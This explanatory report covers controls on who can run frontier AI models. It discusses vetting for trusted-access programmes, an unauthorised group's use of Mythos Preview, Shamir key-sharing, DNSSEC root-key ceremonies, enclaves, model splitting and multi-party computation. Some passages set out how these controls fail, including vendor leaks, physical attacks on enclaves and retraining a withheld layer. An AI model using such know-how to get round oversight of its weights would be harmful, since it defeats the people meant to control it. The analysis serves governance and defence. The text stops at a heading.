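People can also gain access without applying. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of users in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. They had used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloomberg's evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems and had no indication that the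 activity went further. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group was a contractor.

A stricter check on applicants would not have stopped this group, because none of its members had to pass a check. Anthropic had limited the model to organisations it trusted, but it also depended on the staff and suppliers of every company that handled access. The group had been using the model for two weeks when the story came out. Monitoring for cyberattacks may not have helped much, since the users reportedly weren't attempting any.

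The risk of an outsider gaining access grows with the number of organisations involved. Suppose each organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, and with 200 it is about 87%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a programme can't rely on each member being fairly careful. Anthropic's current limits on users, and its requirement that higher-tier members use company accounts and devices, reduce the number of ways an outsider could get in.

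The incident was still much less serious than a theft of the weights would have been, because the developer or host could cut off the group's access.

### What a check can establish

Both companies use Persona, an identity-checking firm. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants need a physical government ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies and digital IDs are not accepted. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal.

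If the identity check works, it shows that a person matching a genuine document was present when the application went in, but not who sends the requests six months later. OpenAI's hardware keys reduce the risk that it is someone else. Each key holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device, so a stolen password is not enough. The owner can still lend the key to someone or pass on the model's answers.

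Nationality is hard to establish. Anthropic accepts either a passport or a driving licence, and a driving licence usually doesn't state nationality. Some people also have two nationalities and need to show only one. A company's registration number shows where it is registered, but not the nationality of its employees. The person who applies has to verify their identity, and an administrator can then add colleagues up to the tier's limit without a new application. To comply with an order like that of 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from two models, a developer would need to know the nationality of every colleague and which of them was using the account at any moment.

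An employer is easier to confirm because reviewers can compare the company's email domain, registration and public records of its work. They rely on the company's word for much else, such as whether it ran background checks.

Nobody can check an applicant's purpose in the same way, because it concerns what the applicant will do later. Certificates and published research show that someone has the skills and has done legitimate work before, but a skilled tester with an honest record could still attack a former employer. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this is only a promise. Contracts and logs make the promise riskier to break, since the developer knows whom to pursue.

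Even honest applicants may be a risk if someone else can exploit their access. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said the company considers whether an applicant's legal environment could let others compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, who might use the abilities for other purposes.

The identity check is only part of the decision. OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a support worker told a rejected applicant that staff could neither override the result nor explain it.

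### Screening a million applicants

A screening process can admit malicious applicants and reject legitimate ones, and even a good process makes both mistakes many times when enough people apply. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply, 1,000 of them are malicious, and the process stops 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of the others. It would admit 50 malicious applicants and reject 19,980 legitimate ones. These rates are illustrative, but the scale is not absurd, given how many organisations and people Anthropic expects to need access.

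| | Admitted | Turned away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 979,020 | 19,980 | 999,000 |
| Total | 979,070 | 20,930 | 1,000,000 |

The check reduces the share of malicious people from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 19,600 of those admitted. But it also turns away 21 legitimate applicants for every malicious one it stops, because far more of the applicants are legitimate. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone is dangerous, and people wrongly rejected may be unable to do their work.

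Whether 50 malicious users are too many depends on what they can do with the model. They might gain little from help with reading malware, but a model that readily builds working attacks could make each of them dangerous. This difference in risk is the best argument for tiers. A company can automate the check for a large, low-risk tier and spend days on each applicant to a small, high-risk one. If only 1,000 people apply to the high-risk tier, and malicious applicants are as common as before, reviewers should expect one. They can also look more closely at the 20 or so legitimate applicants whom the automatic check would have rejected.

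Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If each attempt were independent and had the same error rates, a second attempt would cut the number of legitimate people excluded from 19,980 to about 400. But after ten attempts, about 400 of the 1,000 malicious applicants (40%) would have got in. Real attempts are not independent, since a developer can remember why it rejected someone and ask for better evidence. It has to do this, because otherwise repeated attempts would soon undermine the 95% rejection rate for malicious applicants.

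Neither company treats the initial check as enough. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks are not expected to prevent all misuse and that they work alongside other safeguards. These include monitoring, which gives the developer another chance to catch the 50 malicious users. But a malicious user who does ordinary-looking security work may be hard to spot among nearly a million legitimate ones.

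### Tying access to capability

Anthropic and OpenAI decide where each tier in their own programmes begins and who belongs in it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a general scheme that regulators or independent institutes would run instead. Its principle is that the more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful a system is, the fewer people should have unconditional access to it.

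MAIAM has three tiers:

- **AI for Learning:** small models for students and the public, with deliberately limited abilities. Anyone may use them anonymously, and publishing the weights is appropriate.
- **AI for Exploration:** stronger models for research and business. Users may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring, with stricter conditions for more capable models.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI:** the most capable systems, available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes. Developers log all use and don't publish the weights.

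A system is rated 1, 2 or 3 on each of four things: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the stakes of the field it works in (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). Its tier is the highest of the four ratings, T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S). Suppose an AI research assistant has middling abilities and works in a low-stakes field, but runs for long periods with authority to act on its own. Its ratings might be 2, 3, 1 and 2, which would put it in Tier 3. A developer can't move a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it a tutor, because its capability rating would still be high.

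Toh and Jain also use X for the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody has access) to 1 (anyone can download the model anonymously). X must not exceed a limit, X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), which never rises as capability, autonomy or stakes increase, and never falls as demonstrated safety improves. B reaches zero at a maximum capability, beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system.

To find B, a regulator would decide how much risk is tolerable. Wider access weakens control and so raises the risk, and B is the widest access at which the risk stays tolerable. If screening admitted 500 malicious users per million instead of 50, the risk would reach the same level at a much smaller X. Toh and Jain give neither a formula for the risk nor a figure for what is tolerable, so two regulators could follow the principle and arrive at very different numbers of users.

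Applied strictly, MAIAM would restrict access much more than current practice does. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are, like their predecessors, one model with different safeguards, so the public can use most of its abilities. MAIAM sorts whole systems, so a frontier model would be in Tier 3 even for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. A regulator could avoid this by rating the filtered service as a separate, less capable system, but would then have to trust the filters.

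Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies to assign the tiers because developers who rate their own models lack outside verification, and thresholds set in law are slow and coarse. An independent body could not stop a developer in another country from publishing the weights of an equally capable model. They accept this, and expect their scheme to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive without ending it.

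## Dividing the key among several holders

In the trusted-access programmes of 2026, one company decides who may use a model and can also run it without asking anyone. Distributed keyholding would prevent any single party from running the model alone. The weights are stored encrypted, and several people or organisations, the keyholders, each hold one share of the decryption key. A threshold, written k-of-n, sets how many of the n keyholders must cooperate to unlock the weights. Under a 3-of-5 rule, unlocking them takes any three of the five. Reuel and colleagues use the term shared model governance when a model can run only if all the parties agree, and they list how to enforce it among the field's open problems.

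The simplest way to divide a key is to cut it into pieces. A typical key is a string of 256 ones and zeros. If four people get 64 digits each, any three of them together know all but 64 digits, and a well-funded attacker could find those by trying every combination. If one piece is lost, the rightful owners have to search for the missing digits in the same way.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduced a method with neither fault. The paper starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, every possible group of five needs a lock that none of the five can open. That requires 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, whereas in Shamir's scheme each scientist carries one number.

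### Hiding a number on a line

Take a 2-of-3 scheme in which the secret is the number 11. The dealer, whoever sets up the scheme, draws a line that starts at height 11 and picks its slope at random, in this case 4. The line is f(x) = 11 + 4x. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. The three keyholders get the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3:

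- f(1) = 15
- f(2) = 19, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 23, which leaves 6

The dealer then destroys the line and the original secret.

Suppose the first and third keyholders meet. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the line goes from 15 to 6, a change of −9, which is the same as 8 modulo 17. The slope over these two steps is therefore 8 ÷ 2 = 4. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, which is 15 − 4 = 11. Shamir uses a prime number such as 17 because division modulo a prime always has exactly one answer, except when dividing by zero.

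The first keyholder alone knows only that the line passes through height 15 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 15. If the secret were 3, the slope would have to be 12. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so the keyholder can't learn anything about the secret from this share, even with a faster computer.

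For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve that takes more points to determine. A 3-of-n scheme uses f(x) = s + ax + bx², where s is the secret and a and b are random, and a k-of-n scheme uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. A real scheme also needs a prime larger than any possible key. Each share is then about as long as the key, roughly 32 bytes, however big the model is, so a keyholder could write it on a slip of paper.

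### How many holders should have to agree

Unlocking the weights takes at least k of the n keyholders. If n − k + 1 of them refuse or don't answer, only k − 1 remain, which is one too few. Blocking therefore takes three keyholders under 3-of-5 but only one under 5-of-5, which gives every keyholder a veto.

A lost share has the same effect as a holder's refusal to use it. Obser and Pels (2025) warn in *DNSSEC Key Restore*, a draft internet standard, that lost shares are a particular problem for small and medium-sized teams.

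To compare thresholds, suppose each of five keyholders has a 5% chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to unlock the weights for a bad purpose. Each also has a 5% chance of being out of reach when somebody has a good reason to unlock them. If the keyholders are independent of one another, the chances are:

| Rule | Refusals needed to block | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that too many are out of reach |
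|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2-of-5 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Under 1-of-5, one corrupt keyholder is enough, and the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%. Under 3-of-5, at least three must be corrupt, and the chance of that is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five: 10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5, or about 0.12%. The 10 is the number of ways to pick three people out of five.

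Shamir called schemes with n = 2k − 1, such as 3-of-5, very robust. The owners can lose two of the five shares and still recover the key, and thieves who then obtain two of the remaining three learn nothing about the key.

An even balance makes sense if misuse and delay are equally bad, which they probably aren't for a dangerous model. A blocked request can often wait until a keyholder returns, but nobody can undo a leak. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 prevents misuse when exactly three keyholders are corrupt, and adds a blockage when exactly two are out of reach. With these figures, the second case is 19 times as likely as the first (0.95 ÷ 0.05), so 4-of-5 is the better rule if misuse would be more than 19 times as bad as a blockage. Moving on to 5-of-5 is worthwhile only if misuse would be more than 6,859 times as bad.

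Some keyholders can hold more shares than others. In one of Shamir's examples, signing a company's cheques takes three shares. The president holds three, each vice-president two and each other executive one, so the president can sign alone. An extra share can also give one party a veto. If four of five shares are needed, a party with two can block everyone else, because the others have only three.

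### Holders who fail together

The figures in the table are too optimistic if the keyholders have anything important in common. Suppose two of the five work for the same organisation and are either both corrupt or both honest. Under 3-of-5, the chance of misuse rises from 0.12% to about 0.73%, because a corrupt pair needs only one more corrupt keyholder. If three of the five answer to the same boss, the chance is 5%, the same as if one person held the whole key.

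A shared weakness can also defeat a high threshold. If all five keyholders store their shares on the same kind of device, and there is a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes every share, then the chance of misuse is at least 1% even under 5-of-5. A government with power over all five keyholders poses a similar risk. Choosing keyholders in different countries and institutions, with different equipment, may therefore help more than raising k.

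The risk of collusion is harder to estimate because corruption among keyholders isn't random. Someone who needs to bribe three people will keep asking until three accept. Keyholders who have worked together for years may also start approving requests because their colleagues did.

### The root key of the internet

A scheme of this kind has protected part of the internet since 2010. The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that an entry is genuine, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key, officially called the key signing key (KSK). IANA, which manages the top level of the system, operates the key on behalf of the nonprofit ICANN.

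IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) lets any three of seven "crypto officers" activate the tamper-resistant device that holds the key. If the devices fail, any five of seven "recovery key share holders" can rebuild the key that encrypts the backups. Members of both groups must be independent of ICANN, the ICANN affiliate that operates the key, and Verisign, which maintains the address book's top level. The two sites, in California and Virginia, each have their own seven officers. By the n − k + 1 rule, five officers could block their own site, but blocking both sites would take ten, five from each.

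About four times a year, officers travel to one of the sites for a ceremony. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes the steps:

1. An administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together.
2. One staff member opens the safe that contains the device. Another opens a second safe, full of deposit boxes.
3. Each officer opens a box, which takes the officer's own key and the administrator's key together, and removes a smartcard in a sealed bag.
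4. Three officers insert their cards in the device one after another.
5. The administrator loads the signing request from a portable drive, and the participants confirm that nobody has altered it, for example by having the sender read out a code over a loudspeaker phone.
6. The device signs the keys for the next three months. The participants switch it off, reseal everything and lock it away.

Enough officers must remain present while the device is active. The cards all have the same PIN, which IANA publishes, so the protection comes from the boxes and the people.

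IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) counts at least seven people from four roles in this process. Assuming a 5% dishonesty rate, it estimates the chance of finding a group that would collude at less than one in a million. The officers' threshold provides only part of this protection, since at least three of seven officers would be dishonest 0.38% of the time. The rest comes from also requiring the administrator, the witness and the two people who open the safes. If two people can fill each of these four positions, the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 9.75% per position. The chance of finding such a group is then 0.38% × (9.75%)^4, or about one in three million.

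That calculation again assumes that each person is corrupt or honest independently of the others, although the administrators and witnesses are all staff. If the people in those four positions were either all corrupt or all honest, with a 5% chance that all were corrupt, the figure would be about one in 5,300.

### What happened in 2020

ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the representatives deliberately live all over the world to reduce risk. This protects the signing key against a local disaster, but in spring 2020 the pandemic stopped representatives from travelling. IANA considered asking them to send in the keys to the boxes that held their cards, or drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a public mailing list that using the cards without the representatives present would destroy confidence in the arrangement.

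Four officers sent their keys to the staff, who stood in for them at the April ceremony (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). According to The Register (2020), the participants produced signatures covering nine months instead of three so that they would not have to meet again soon. An earlier ceremony had run late because a locksmith needed two working days to drill through a lock. IANA (2020) put that delay at four days and had worried that the work might not finish before the officers had to fly home.

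The pandemic also delayed plans to replace the root key in 2021. A timeline published by NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, gives 11 October 2026 as the date the new key will first be used. Part of the delay arose because IANA generated a key in 2023 but abandoned it as the hardware was reaching the end of its life.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) still allows staff to film themselves drilling the boxes open and then use the cards, if the officers can't attend and there is no time to wait. Staff can do this because the cards are in IANA's own building. The 3-of-7 rule therefore depends on locks, cameras and witnesses, and the operator can override it. The recovery shares give stronger protection against the operator because their holders keep them elsewhere.

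IANA can also replace its root key if it is lost. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020) says that the operator will make a new one within 48 hours and give the rest of the internet at least 30 days to start trusting it. The keyholders of an AI model couldn't recover this way, because a new key can't decrypt weights encrypted with the old one. If too many shares of the model's key disappear, the developer has to train the model again unless it has kept a readable copy, which would let it run the model without the keyholders.

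### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The US military's two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or its critical components. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. IANA has a similar rule for entering and staying in its ceremony and safe rooms.

In a launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers check that a launch order is authentic, then turn their keys at the same time. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This is a 2-of-2 rule, so either officer can stop that crew from acting. Normally, a launch also takes commands from two of the five launch centres in a squadron, which is a 2-of-5 rule. Four centres would have to refuse in order to block a launch, so one officer's refusal does not stop the squadron. Together, the two rules make it hard for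 one crew to launch without orders or to prevent an ordered launch.

The two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons applies to the people carrying out the order. The US president can give that order without anyone's consent. A company could similarly require two engineers to turn keys before a model runs, and still leave the decision to run it to its chief executive.

### Losing, replacing and refreshing shares

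Keyholders retire, die and misplace their shares. IANA checks every year that each recovery holder still has their share, and asks holders to name an emergency contact. Under the 5-of-7 rule, losing two shares leaves no spare, and losing a third makes recovery from the shares impossible. IANA's policy requires separate plans for losing two to four shares and for losing more than four. That boundary makes sense because anyone who found five lost shares could rebuild the recovery key.

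When a recovery holder steps down, the successor gets the same share in the same sealed bag, or in a new bag if the old one is worn. The administrator and a witness check the bag's serial number, and the new holder checks the seal. This procedure is simple, but it relies on the bag as evidence that the old holder never copied the share. Once all seven holders had been replaced, fourteen people would have had custody of the shares.

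Alternatively, Shamir's scheme allows the shares to be changed without changing the secret. In the 2-of-3 example, someone draws a second line that starts at zero, such as g(x) = 5x, and gives the three keyholders one height each: 5, 10 and 15. Each keyholder adds the new number to their old share. Modulo 17, the shares 15, 2 and 6 become 3, 12 and 4. These lie on the line 11 + 9x, so the secret is still 11, and nobody had to reveal it.

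An old share no longer works with a new one. If a thief stole the first keyholder's 15 last year and the third keyholder's 4 this year, the same calculation would give 12 instead of the key, 11. Shamir therefore recommended frequent refreshes, which stop an attacker from collecting shares slowly. But two old shares still give 11, so refreshing works only if the keyholders destroy their old shares. If enough former keyholders to recover the key may have kept their old shares, the owner has to encrypt the weights again with a new key and destroy every copy encrypted with the old one. That won't help if someone has already stolen one of those copies.

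Adding a keyholder is easy too. On the original line, a fourth share would be f(4) = 27, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17, and the other three shares stay the same. But adding people without raising the threshold weakens protection against misuse. If each holder has a 5% chance of being corrupted, going from 3-of-5 to 3-of-7 roughly triples the risk that at least three are corrupted, from 0.12% to 0.38%.

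These changes can be slow. IANA's procedure for issuing a new set of recovery shares requires all seven holders to attend, though fewer can recover the key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists a dozen backups who could replace a holder. Publishing the names lets outsiders check whether the holders are independent, but it also lets attackers learn whom to approach.

### After the weights are unlocked

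Shamir imagined a cheque-signing machine that accepts three cards, rebuilds the company's signing key, signs and then destroys its copy of the key. If the machine does this properly, the cardholders have authorised only one cheque and must meet again for the next. The root key works in much the same way. Each of its signatures lasts at most 21 days, and the officers have to return about every three months to authorise more. If enough of them refuse to come, the signatures eventually run out, unless the operator uses its emergency powers.

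Decrypting a model's weights even once exposes the whole model. When three of five keyholders combine their shares, the machine they use holds the key and then the decrypted weights, and whoever controls that machine may be able to copy both. Anyone with a copy of the decrypted weights can run the model on any suitable chips without further consent, even if all five keyholders change their minds and destroy their shares. Keyholders who agree to unlock a model for a one-day safety test are therefore trusting the tester indefinitely.

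Cryptography can let several parties share a key without anyone ever holding all of it. Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, describes software for medical research in which the parties create a key jointly, so they don't have to trust a dealer to hand out the shares. To decrypt, each party applies its own share separately, and another party combines the partial results. This version needs every party to take part. It also assumes that they follow the protocol, since a faulty contribution can corrupt the result without any error message. Whoever receives the decrypted result can still read it, so if the parties used this method to unlock a model, the recipient would have the weights.

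The developer has usually had readable copies of the weights since training, so dividing the key restricts the developer only if it has deleted all of those copies, which the other keyholders can't easily verify, or if it kept the weights locked away from its own staff from the start. To have a say in every later run, the keyholders would need to prevent anyone from obtaining the readable weights, for example by confining the weights to an enclave or splitting the computation itself among several parties.

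## Requiring consent for every run

Researchers have proposed four main ways for keyholders to keep their say after a model is unlocked: keeping the weights inside protected hardware, giving each party a piece of the model, computing on numbers that no party can read, and building chips that enforce jointly approved rules.

A popular service handles too many requests for people to consider each one, so in practice a keyholder would set a rule or a quota of requests and have a computer apply it.

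### Keeping the weights in an enclave

An enclave is meant to hide the decrypted weights from the machine's owner while the model runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a common arrangement. An Intel processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and detects tampering. The software that manages the physical machine never has the encryption keys. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the GPUs (the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic) and the connections between them.

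Keyholders also need to know what is running in the enclave, which is the purpose of attestation. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write an attestation σ as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The hash is a short fingerprint of the software, and in practice any change to the software changes the hash. The nonce is a random number that the person checking has just chosen, so the operator can't reuse an attestation made before the software was changed. The hardware signs both with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The person checking verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

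With a key divided under a 3-of-5 rule, joint control could work like this:

1. The keyholders examine a program for running the model and agree on its fingerprint.
2. The operator starts the program in an enclave, without the weights.
3. Each keyholder sends a nonce and checks the attestation that comes back.
4. At least three keyholders send their shares, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
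5. The program rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights inside the enclave.
6. Before every run, the program asks the keyholders' servers for permission, and it stops if fewer than three agree.

Step 6 turns one-time consent into consent for every run. The operator can't remove this step unnoticed, because removing it would change the program's fingerprint and the keyholders would withhold their shares.

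AIGovTool, a demonstration using a small medical model on an Intel processor, has put a version of that step into practice. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a "custodian" who owns a model and a "borrower" who runs it on the borrower's own machines. The enclave starts empty and contacts the custodian's server, which sends the model after checking the attestation. The custodian gives the borrower an allowance of requests, and before each run the enclave checks with the custodian's server that some of it is left. If the custodian turns that server off, every further request fails. Only one custodian decided whether runs could proceed, but the enclave could send the same check to several servers and count their responses.

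Enclaves slow a model down, partly because the hardware has to encrypt data that moves between chips. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on a server with eight Nvidia Blackwell chips by running the same work with the protection on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion weights produced about 1.5% less text per second on four chips and about 3% less on eight. But a smaller model, run on a standard version of a popular serving program, produced 34–39% less.

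Most of that larger loss was avoidable. Without protection, a GPU can start on the next token while the processor is still reading the last one, but with protection on, the standard program made the GPU wait. A patched version removed the wait, and in most tests on a single chip the loss fell to around 1%. The protection also adds at least 12 microseconds to every instruction the processor sends to the GPU. One test needed about 185 instructions per step, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Bundling the instructions avoids nearly all of this delay.

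Some costs remained even in a good set-up. The eight-chip server lost about 14% when the answers were short, and training lost 10–13%.

Results on the H100, an older Nvidia chip, vary more. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found throughput losses of 4–8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on one H100 in Google's cloud and found that answers took 21–30% longer. Throughput fell 15% for the smaller model (from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second) and 17% for the larger (from 994 to 820). The paper did not trace the cause, but the Blackwell results suggest that the configuration could account for much of the slowdown.

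A company can make up even the worst of these losses by renting more chips. Keeping the weights secret is harder, and none of these speed tests measured whether the enclave does so. The keyholders have to trust the chip manufacturers, since anyone with a manufacturer's signing keys could fake an attestation. They also have to trust the software inside the enclave, which in the virtual-machine design includes a whole operating system. An older Intel design, SGX, protects a smaller program, so there is less to check, but Chrapek and colleagues found it considerably harder to use with complex software.

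Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attacks, as researchers have shown, and one successful attack would be enough to end joint control. The operator whom the keyholders want to restrain may have the machine in its own building. Petrie and Aarne (2025) noted in *Part II* of a series on hardware for AI governance that Nvidia did not claim its protection would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They thought enclaves might be secure enough for regulation within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major attack on its own machines, but were more doubtful about agreements between rival states.

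### Giving each party a piece of the model

If no single machine holds all the weights, breaking into one machine yields only part of the model. In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues proposed dividing a neural network between parties so that each has to take part in every run. Suppose Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. To run the model, Alice puts the input through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who completes the calculation, so either of them can block a run by refusing.

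They can train the model together in the same way, without either having to show the other any weights. Bob compares the model's answer with the correct one, adjusts his layers, and sends Alice the information she needs to adjust hers.

Splitting the model adds hardly any computation, though the parties have to exchange data at every step. In the simplest form, every party must consent, but the parties can set other thresholds by duplicating pieces. For a 2-of-3 rule, they could cut the model into three pieces and give each party a different pair. Any two parties would then have the whole model between them.

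The weakness is that Bob may be able to replace Alice's layer by training a new one. To measure how hard this is, Martic and colleagues assumed an attacker who has everything except the missing piece, including all the training data. They defined the hardness of completing a model as

hardness(α) = the minimum, over retraining methods, of E[C′(α) / C(α)]

Here C(α) is the number of training steps the original model took to reach performance level α, and C′(α) is the number the attacker needs to reach the same level. E is the average over the randomness in training. The level α runs from 0, an untrained model, to 1, the original at its best. If an untrained model got every picture wrong and the finished one got 25% wrong, α = 0.9 would mean getting 32.5% wrong. A hardness of 0 means the missing piece gives no protection, and a hardness of 1 means the attacker gains nothing over starting from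 scratch.

In each experiment, the researchers trained a model, replaced one layer or block with random numbers, and retrained the model until it recovered. They first tested two networks that classify photographs. For AlexNet, which has eight layers, full recovery typically took 39–44% of the original training, whichever layer was replaced. For ResNet50, which has 50 layers, it took about 35%.

Partial recovery often took much less training. ResNet50 returned to the 90% level in 2–15% of the steps the original had needed to reach it. AlexNet took half the original steps to reach the 90% level, but only 8–22% to reach the 80% level. Martic and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 recovers more easily because its skip connections carry information past some layers, so no layer is solely responsible for any one feature. Current language models also have skip connections, so the method may work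 less well on them.

The number of missing weights made little difference to how much training was needed to replace them. AlexNet's first layer has only 0.14% of the network's weights, yet replacing it typically took 39% of the original training. A party could therefore hold a small piece and still have a meaningful veto. The piece should be a complete layer, because Martic and colleagues expected that an attacker missing a few weights from every layer would recover easily, since networks can learn to tolerate such gaps.

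Models that play games were generally harder to complete. The table shows how much retraining full recovery took, using the better of the main methods for each missing part.

| Model | Task | Full recovery, as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classifying photographs | 39–44% |
| ResNet50 | Classifying photographs | 34–36% |
| A3C | 44 Atari games | 11–66% |
| Rainbow, without its stored experience | 54 Atari games | 70–71% |
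| Rainbow, with its stored experience | 54 Atari games | 39–52% |
| IMPALA | 28 three-dimensional game levels | 39–51% |

A game-playing model learns from its own play, and with a layer missing it plays too badly to produce useful examples. This is why retraining Rainbow took much less compute when the attacker also had a store of games that the finished model had played. A party to a split language model might have a similar advantage if it had kept records of what the other party's layers produced.

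All these figures are upper bounds, because the researchers tried only a few retraining methods and thought much faster ones likely existed. The models are also old and small, so the results may not carry over to a current language model. If they did, fully recovering the performance of a model that cost $300 million to train would cost $120 million, or 40% of the original cost. That would deter most thieves, but perhaps not a government or a rival developer. Recovering 90% of the performance would cost at most $45 million, if it took the same share of the training cost as it did for ResNet50.

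### Computing on numbers nobody can read

Cryptography can give much stronger protection than splitting by layers, because it can ensure that a party learns nothing from its share. In secure multi-party computation, the parties divide every number into random-looking shares and calculate with the shares.

Alice and Bob can split a single weight, 5, using arithmetic modulo 17 as before. Alice holds 12 and Bob holds 10, which add up to 22, or 5 modulo 17. Neither share reveals anything about the weight. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, each multiplies their own share by 3. Alice gets 36, or 2 modulo 17, and Bob gets 30, or 13 modulo 17. The two results add up to 15, which is 5 × 3. Alice and Bob have used the weight without either seeing it, and neither could have done so alone.

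The work grows when the input is secret too. If the weight is a₁ + b₁ and the input is a₂ + b₂, where Alice holds the a's and Bob holds the b's, their product is

a₁a₂ + a₁b₂ + b₁a₂ + b₁b₂

Alice can calculate the first term and Bob the last, but the middle two combine secrets from both. They can obtain shares of these using random numbers prepared in advance, but this requires them to exchange messages. Neural networks also contain steps that aren't simple sums and products, such as setting negative numbers to zero. These steps require comparing hidden numbers, which is even slower than multiplying them.

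With homomorphic encryption, one computer does all the arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer. If several keyholders each hold part of the decryption key, the operator can calculate as much as it likes, but nobody can read an answer until enough keyholders help decrypt it. They need to be careful about what they decrypt, because the same key may also decrypt the weights. The computer could also return the result of a different calculation, because homomorphic encryption alone doesn't prove which calculation it ran.

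Both methods add a large computational overhead. Chrapek and colleagues put it at up to 10,000 times ordinary computation for homomorphic encryption. For multi-party computation, Martic and colleagues gave a minimum of about 24 times for each multiplication, not counting the extra communication. Duddu and He report that cryptographic methods for running generative models take hundreds of seconds per token. At 200 seconds per token, a 300-token answer would take almost 17 hours.

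Small models run much faster on recent two-server systems. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) gave each server one GPU and measured a single pass of 128 tokens through a model, which is enough to predict the next token. GPT-2 took 1.07 seconds, a quarter less than with the best previous system of this type. GPT-Neo, a larger model, took 5.1 seconds, and the servers had to exchange 3.9 gigabytes.

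These times would be longer for keyholders in different places. For BERT-base, another small language model, Ma and colleagues measured 1.15 seconds and projected 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a longer-distance link with a 4-millisecond delay. The delay between continents would be many times longer, so spreading keyholders out to make them more independent would also make this method slower.

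Each run also uses up a set of cryptographic keys prepared in advance, which for GPT-Neo came to 66 gigabytes. The design assumes that a trusted dealer makes these keys. In a system for joint control, the dealer could also block a run by not supplying the next set.

Ma and colleagues built FuseFSS mainly to hide users' prompts, and by default they treat the weights as public. Joint control would require the servers to hold the weights as shares. FuseFSS can also work this way, but the reported times don't show how fast it would be for a large model. The security proof assumes that both servers follow the protocol and don't collude. If they combined their shares of the weights, each would have the complete model.

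Hiding the prompts keeps the keyholders from seeing what the user wants, though they can see that a run is about to happen and perhaps who asked for it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference may make it harder to monitor abuse. They suggest controlling who has access, limiting how much each user can do, and checking answers when the system reveals them.

### Chips that enforce approved rules

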